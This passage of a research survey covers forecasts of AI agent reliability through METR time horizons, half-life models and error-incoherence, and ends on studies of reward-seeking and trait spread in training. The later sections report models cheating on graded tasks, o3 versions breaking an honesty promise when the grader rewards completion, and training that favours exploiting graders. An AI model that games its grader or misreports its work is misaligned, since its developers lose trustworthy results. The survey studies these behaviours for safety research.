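| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming a distribution of difficulties, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on that assumption. Assuming a beta distribution, a common choice, gave a predicted failure rate at least 85 times too low on the arithmetic problems. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one problem that the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends giving hard problems more attempts than easy ones. Under its formula, a forecast for 1,000 attempts should concentrate on problems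 with a $p$ of about 1 in 2,000.

Achille and Soatto present their theory as a strong justification for the power laws seen in reasoning models. Their power law describes how more training data speeds up finding a solution, not how failures decline with repeated attempts. Their link between information and speed also holds by definition, so testing it would require estimating a problem's $p$ from what the model has already learned, before counting successes.

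*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes testable forecasts. It treats each doubling of the number of attempts as one unit of help, and fits a formula for how a model's score depends on its scale and the help it gets. It then predicts the single-attempt scores of models at scales left out of the fit. These predictions were generally better than a baseline that ignored repeated attempts, but worse than the paper's main method, which combines several forecasts. A small model's results over many attempts therefore carry some information about how a larger model will do in a single attempt.

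## Task duration and forecasts of reliability

Counting successes over thousands of attempts is slow when each attempt takes hours, and it is impossible for a task that no agent has tried. Most forecasters therefore use a simpler measure of difficulty, how long the task would take a skilled person. Their main source is METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR gives each agent a time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

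### How METR measures a time horizon

The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how it works. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in all. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, so attempts of 30 minutes and two hours give one hour. AI agents then try the same task, usually several times each.

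METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on tasks that take a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as $t$ grows. The 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ is one half. Each doubling of $t$ divides the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is two, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

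Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. The researchers had too few tasks to estimate a horizon for a 95% success rate.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on about half of 12-hour tasks on average, but its reliability on any one of them may be much higher or lower. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task. In 83% of the groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success had depended only on the task's duration, this would have happened in about 60% of them.

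### The figures for 2026

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her entire 20th-to-80th percentile range for December.

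The interval is so wide because the test has few very long tasks, and an agent that completes nearly every task leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* describes the tasks as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, but METR listed newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it also judged at least 16% of the scored successes illegitimate.

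In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

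The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. The trend is more robust because an error that doubled every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged.

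### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an even simpler curve. It is the constant-error formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ is

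$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

For a success rate of 99%, the fraction is about 1/69. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. The table compares the half-life model with two logistic curves that have the same 50% horizon. Doubling a task's duration halves the odds of success on the first curve and reduces them by 43% on the second.

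| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic, odds halve | Logistic, odds fall 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 3 h | 2 h 7 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 20 min | 46 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 7 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 62 s | 43 s | 8 s |

The choice of curve has little effect on the horizon near 50% success, but it changes the 99.9% horizon by a factor of eight. It also changes the forecast of when agents will become reliable. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, that delay is a little over two years, compared with nearly three years on the last curve.

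Ord compared by eye how well his curve and METR's fitted the data for six agents. His curve fitted some agents better and others worse, and did about as well overall with one fewer parameter. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, which is closer to a quarter.

The model does not fit people well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for six hours.) The difference may arise because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord points out that combining results from people of different ability would also produce a slower decline, even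 if each person had a constant failure rate.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded, partly from curves that Fergus Hamilton had fitted, that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". On this view, an agent that has worked for a few hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

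Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's success curves cannot show how an agent's failure rate changes within a task. Each task has only one length, so nobody sees how the agent would have done on a longer version. The curve could flatten because some tasks are easier per minute than others, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. If doubling the duration cuts the odds of success by less than half, the same curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

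If every task had its own constant failure rate, and long tasks were no harder per minute than short ones, four runs at a one-hour task would carry the same risk as one run at a four-hour task. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four would then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who analysed METR's runs and found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This suggests that one long run is riskier than four short ones, as it would be if the failure rate rose during a task.

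In Zhao's own analysis, nine of ten leading models showed a rising rate on the newer set of tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

All these readings assume that the first hour of a long task is no harder than the same hour's work on its own. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96.

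The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to the level of a short chain. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents at work. But if a similar effect occurs in long projects, squaring the success rate for one day's work would overestimate the success rate for two days' work. Splitting the project at a point where someone can verify the result would avoid part of the loss.

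### Research tasks at OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score nearly all of the original ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the tasks that its researchers actually gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

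| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success declined more slowly with duration than a constant failure rate predicts. Tasks in the second band take about twice as long, so a constant failure rate would have reduced a 46% success rate to about 21%, and 23% to about 5%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the difference. Researchers may also have given agents long tasks only when they thought the agent had a good chance of succeeding.

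Forecasts of high reliability from the October figures also depend on the choice of curve. If the typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A constant failure rate that matches the first point gives a similar 50% horizon, 2.5 hours, but an 80% horizon of 49 minutes.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures refute forecasts based on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizon, which gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents. When he used the same models for both figures, the ratio was 33.

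Part of this gap may be due to the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. METR counts only successful human attempts when it times a task, so most of its tasks are known to be possible. A real job may turn out to be impossible, and a forecast of whether an agent will finish it needs to allow for that.

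### What human time leaves out

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, an 11-fold difference in the odds of success. In the October data, a task would have to become nearly 40 times as long to reduce the odds that much. Some of the difference may come from duration, since the two kinds of work may not take equally long, but a person can spend hours watching a training run without doing anything difficult.

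Ord gives rote mathematics as an example of work that takes people a very long time and computers almost none. The 15-disc Tower of Hanoi is another, since a person making one move a second would need nine hours to solve it. AI systems have also failed at some tasks that people do at a glance, such as simple spatial reasoning.

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but not within every range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Increasing an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also cite two studies outside software, one by METR on video understanding and one from 2026 on a broad range of economically relevant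 tasks, which found that human time was only weakly related to AI success.

### Item response models and demand levels

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from who succeeds at it, without needing to know its duration. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses it to combine many benchmarks into one score for each model. A single score hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A high score also doesn't guarantee adequate work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models with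 the highest scores on the index.

An item response model alone cannot forecast success at a new task, because nobody has attempted the task and its difficulty is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian therefore predict a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, and allow for variation between tasks. Their curve can bend to follow the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. To test the model, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted it to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Its average score was better than the usual logistic curve's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement was for older AI systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

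Researchers can use demand levels to forecast success at a new task without timing anyone. In ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model rates each question on 18 scales for different kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A statistical model then learns which ratings go with failure for a particular AI system. Zhou and colleagues reported that this predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than methods that worked directly from the text. CIRCE, the method that uses a problem's network of constraints, ranked problems slightly better than its strongest competitor, a predictor based on demand ratings.

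These results cannot show which predictor is best. Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on agents doing software tasks, while the comparison with CIRCE used short problems in logic, mathematics and planning, all from sets that the predictors had partly seen. A fair comparison would have to test the predictors on the same agents doing the same unseen tasks.

### What the complexity measures could add

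Cotra's forecast, Ord's half-life model and the projections that Naam criticises all measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. None of them uses proof length, circuit depth or the amount of search required, and no published forecast of AI agents' reliability appears to use them either. The most similar forecasts are of test scores. CIRCE uses the structure of a problem's constraints, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* uses the number of attempts, which is related to the amount of search.

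Measuring how much search a task requires could improve these forecasts the most, because human time combines finding a solution with carrying it out. An engineer might spend four hours on a routine change, or spend most of the four hours looking for a fault and then fix it in ten minutes. An agent that can test its own fixes may do much better on the second task if it makes several attempts. If the agent had a 46% chance of success on every task, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 84% of the time, but extra attempts would add nothing if it always completed the same 46% of tasks. For many tasks in METR's data, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that agents are often closer to always completing the same tasks.

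Circuit depth measures how much of the work must happen in order. Eight hours of work could be eight unrelated one-hour reports or a single calculation in which every hour depends on the one before. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each hour right completes either job without a mistake 43% of the time. But the agent can redo a bad report in an hour, whereas a mistake at the start of the calculation spoils everything after it. Nobody can work out the minimum depth of an ordinary software project, but an experienced engineer could say which parts depend on which.

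Proof length would help these forecasts least, because it applies to few of their tasks and is usually unknown until someone has found a proof. Human time can also be unknown, since METR cannot time a task that no person has completed. Before November 2026, a forecaster could not have looked up the human time or the proof length for the Riemann hypothesis.

Nguyen and Fithian's method can be used to test any of these additions. Researchers could add an estimate of how much search a task requires, or a map of its dependencies, to a model that already includes human time. They could then fit the model to some families of tasks and see whether it predicts the others better. Tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes would be a good place to start, because human time explains so little in that range.

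## Whether errors stay consistent as tasks get harder

A reliability forecast estimates how often an agent will achieve its assigned goal, but not what it does when it fails. An agent that fails half of its tasks might go wrong differently on every attempt, or it might pursue the same unwanted goal each time. The second case is the classic worry in AI safety, because errors in the same direction can add up.

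In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. He supported it with a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, non-human beings and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the errors of language models.

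### Splitting error into bias and variance

Their method uses a standard identity from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training many models and comparing them. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and ask it the same question many times. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $i$:

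$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

At 0, the model makes exactly the same error every time. At 1, its errors have no consistent part.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0). The Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one, so each wrong answer scores 2. If a model is right half the time and otherwise always picks the second option, its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its average error is 1, so the remaining 0.5 is variance. If a model instead picks the second option 95% of the time and the right one otherwise, its average answer is (0.05, 0.95, 0, 0), and almost all of its error is bias.

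| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50%, same wrong option 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Right 50%, three wrong options equally often | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Right 5%, same wrong option 95% | 1.90 | 1.805 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Right 99%, same wrong option 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it gets a question wrong, its error-incoherence on that question equals its chance of being right. The last model in the table is therefore the most incoherent by this measure, although it rarely makes a mistake.

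Error-incoherence is also the share of the error that averaging unlimited attempts would remove. Averaging would halve the first model's error but remove only 5% of the third model's.

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a different formula, based on the logarithms of probabilities. With the paper's settings, it would give about 95% for the first model and 5% for the third if applied to plain answers. The absolute figures therefore depend heavily on the formula, but the trends were similar with every formula they tried. They also let the leading models give a probability for each option, so that an unsure model did not have to pick one at random.

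### What the experiments found

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions about topics such as self-preservation. They also tried to fix the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or bug.

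Their most robust finding is that errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning. They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench, and the pattern held in every setting. The open-ended safety questions had no single right answer, so the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied, and this variation also increased with length. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

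On SWE-bench, the error is the share of software tests that a model's code fails. For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. A rise in error-incoherence across many tests therefore means that a larger share of the failures came from tests that the model passed on other attempts. If a model failed a test on all 30 attempts, with a different bug each time, its error would still be perfectly consistent by this measure.

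Hägele and colleagues next split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. They found much higher incoherence in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same.

The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers grouped 5,700 MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were less incoherent on the easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

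They also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew, so the remaining errors were more incoherent.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, but by much less than the difference in incoherence between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduced it more. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging $E$ attempts divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. For the first model in the table, averaging ten attempts would reduce error-incoherence from 50% to 9%. An agent cannot average irreversible actions in this way.

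### Reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty

A "hard" question in these experiments is one that a model reasoned about for a long time. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so length tracked difficulty to some extent. But Hägele and colleagues did not measure proof length, circuit depth or the amount of search required, and earlier experiments give reasons to doubt that reasoning length can replace these measures. Verma's models wrote no more for formulas with long proofs than for those with short ones, and Caldarella and colleagues found that models often kept reasoning long after they had reached the right answer.

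Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the correlation between longer attempts and less consistent answers could still have another explanation. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The correlation could still help a forecaster, but it would not show that models lose track of their goal as they work.

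The bowl experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers set the number of steps. Incoherence rose over the steps in all the models, though it eventually levelled off in the smaller ones. However, every step repeats the same simple calculation, so the experiment varies the length of the task but not the difficulty of each step.

The shuffled cups would make a better test. Five cups can end up in 120 arrangements, so a model's wrong answers can scatter or cluster, and researchers know how the required computation grows with the number of shuffles. Verma's yes-or-no formulas would not work because each has only one possible wrong answer, so error-incoherence on a formula would equal the model's accuracy.

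### The dispute over "coherence"

The paper soon drew criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM accepted that incoherence might increase with task length but objected to most of the rest. Among other things, RobertM argued that the technical definition has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent but could still be pursuing a harmful goal. The definition would also count a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same output.

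RobertM also thought the paper described the effect of size selectively, since in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. A separate objection to the bowl experiment was that a small transformer misses the bottom of the bowl because it lacks ability, so its bias is not evidence about whether a capable system would be disposed to pursue the wrong goal.

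One of the researchers replied under the post, agreeing with some of these points and conceding that the text overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and distinguished it from two other things people call coherence, making few errors and making related errors within a single attempt. The team then revised the paper and its blog post, changing "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still regard the results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for.

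The new name settles the argument about wording but not the one about what the measure can predict. The example with tiny errors does not refute the measure, which was always meant to describe the make-up of errors, not their number. Rare errors that differ between attempts are also less worrying than rare errors that all serve one purpose, because many copies of a model would not be working towards the same unwanted outcome. The objection about ability is harder to answer. Bias on a science question usually means the model has learned something wrong, so a trend in that kind of bias is weak evidence about goals. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that variance also has several causes, which call for different remedies.

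### A stable aim with unreliable results

An agent can have a constant aim and still make errors that look almost random. Suppose an archer always aims one metre to the left of the target, and her arrows scatter around that point with a standard deviation of three metres. Her average squared error is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$, of which 90% is variance, so her errors are highly incoherent. If practice reduces the scatter to ten centimetres without changing her aim, the average squared error falls to 1.01, only 1% of it is variance, and her errors are almost perfectly consistent.

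If a system is like the archer, it could have high error-incoherence today but make consistent errors as it becomes more capable. Even before then, a small consistent bias can matter if it is repeated often enough. Suppose a purchasing agent overpays a favoured supplier by £1 per order on average, with independent random errors of about £3. Hardly anyone would notice the bias in a single order, but after 900 orders the supplier would have received about £900 too much, give or take £90.

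An agent's unreliability does protect against some harmful plans. A plan that needs many correct steps in a row will usually fail if the agent doesn't correct its errors, however firmly it holds to its goal. This protection weakens as agents' time horizons grow.

Low reliability on hard tasks is poor evidence that a system lacks a stable aim. The mathematicians who failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis made many different mistakes, though they all had the same goal. Consistent errors are also poor evidence that a system has an aim, because a model that has learned a false date will repeat it every time.

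### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to look for an aim is to change what a system believes about how to achieve it and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for one possible aim, pleasing the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work during training). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

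This differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that seeks reward without hacking. It considers cheating on software tests but refrains because it expects the grader to detect it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that shares their intentions.

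Højmark and colleagues separate the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party likes, and never how AI models respond. If $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses a style that its grader supposedly prefers, and $R_2$ is the rate at which the second copy uses the same style when users supposedly prefer it, the measure is

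$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents need to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

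They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more, on average, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

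| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

These results also show that error-incoherence can be a poor guide to a model's aim. If the promise test counts as a single question and honesty as the right answer, the late version's error-incoherence is 13% when it believes the grader rewards completion and 91% when it believes the grader rewards honesty. By that measure, the same model goes from consistently wrong to mostly erratic, although in both cases it is largely doing what it thinks the grader wants. Neither research team makes this comparison, but it follows from the definition and the published rates.

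The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part from missing the training objective and a part from an objective that differs from what the developers intended. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, the second part will dominate as models improve. A model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes shows this second kind of bias.

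It is unclear how widely the o3 result applies. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, and the upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. They cannot rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one party. In December, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). So reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but does not always.

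### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards

A model can acquire a consistent tendency even if the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how, using an equation that the biologist George Price developed for natural selection. Let $s$ be how strongly an output shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

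$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the output. A flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. That leaves the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait gain more probability than outputs without it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. If 60% of the right answers agree with a hint from the user, but only 40% of the wrong ones do, the step raises agreement with the hint from 50% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

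Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. They then measured how often a wrong hint pulled the model towards the suggested answer. The sum of the covariances over the training run closely matched the measured change. The calculation requires the model's probabilities before and after each step, so it can explain a past change but not forecast one.

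Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. A trick that exploits one programming exercise becomes more likely only when that exercise comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by every exercise.

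The difficulty of the training tasks could also matter. Suppose that on easy tasks, honest attempts and attempts to satisfy the grader by any means both earn the reward 95% of the time. Training then favours neither. On tasks where an honest solution takes a lot of search, honest attempts might succeed 5% of the time and attempts to exploit the grader 50%. Training would then favour exploiting the grader, and more strongly the more search an honest solution takes. Price's equation implies this if rewarded outputs gain probability, but none of these studies tested it by varying the amount of search required.
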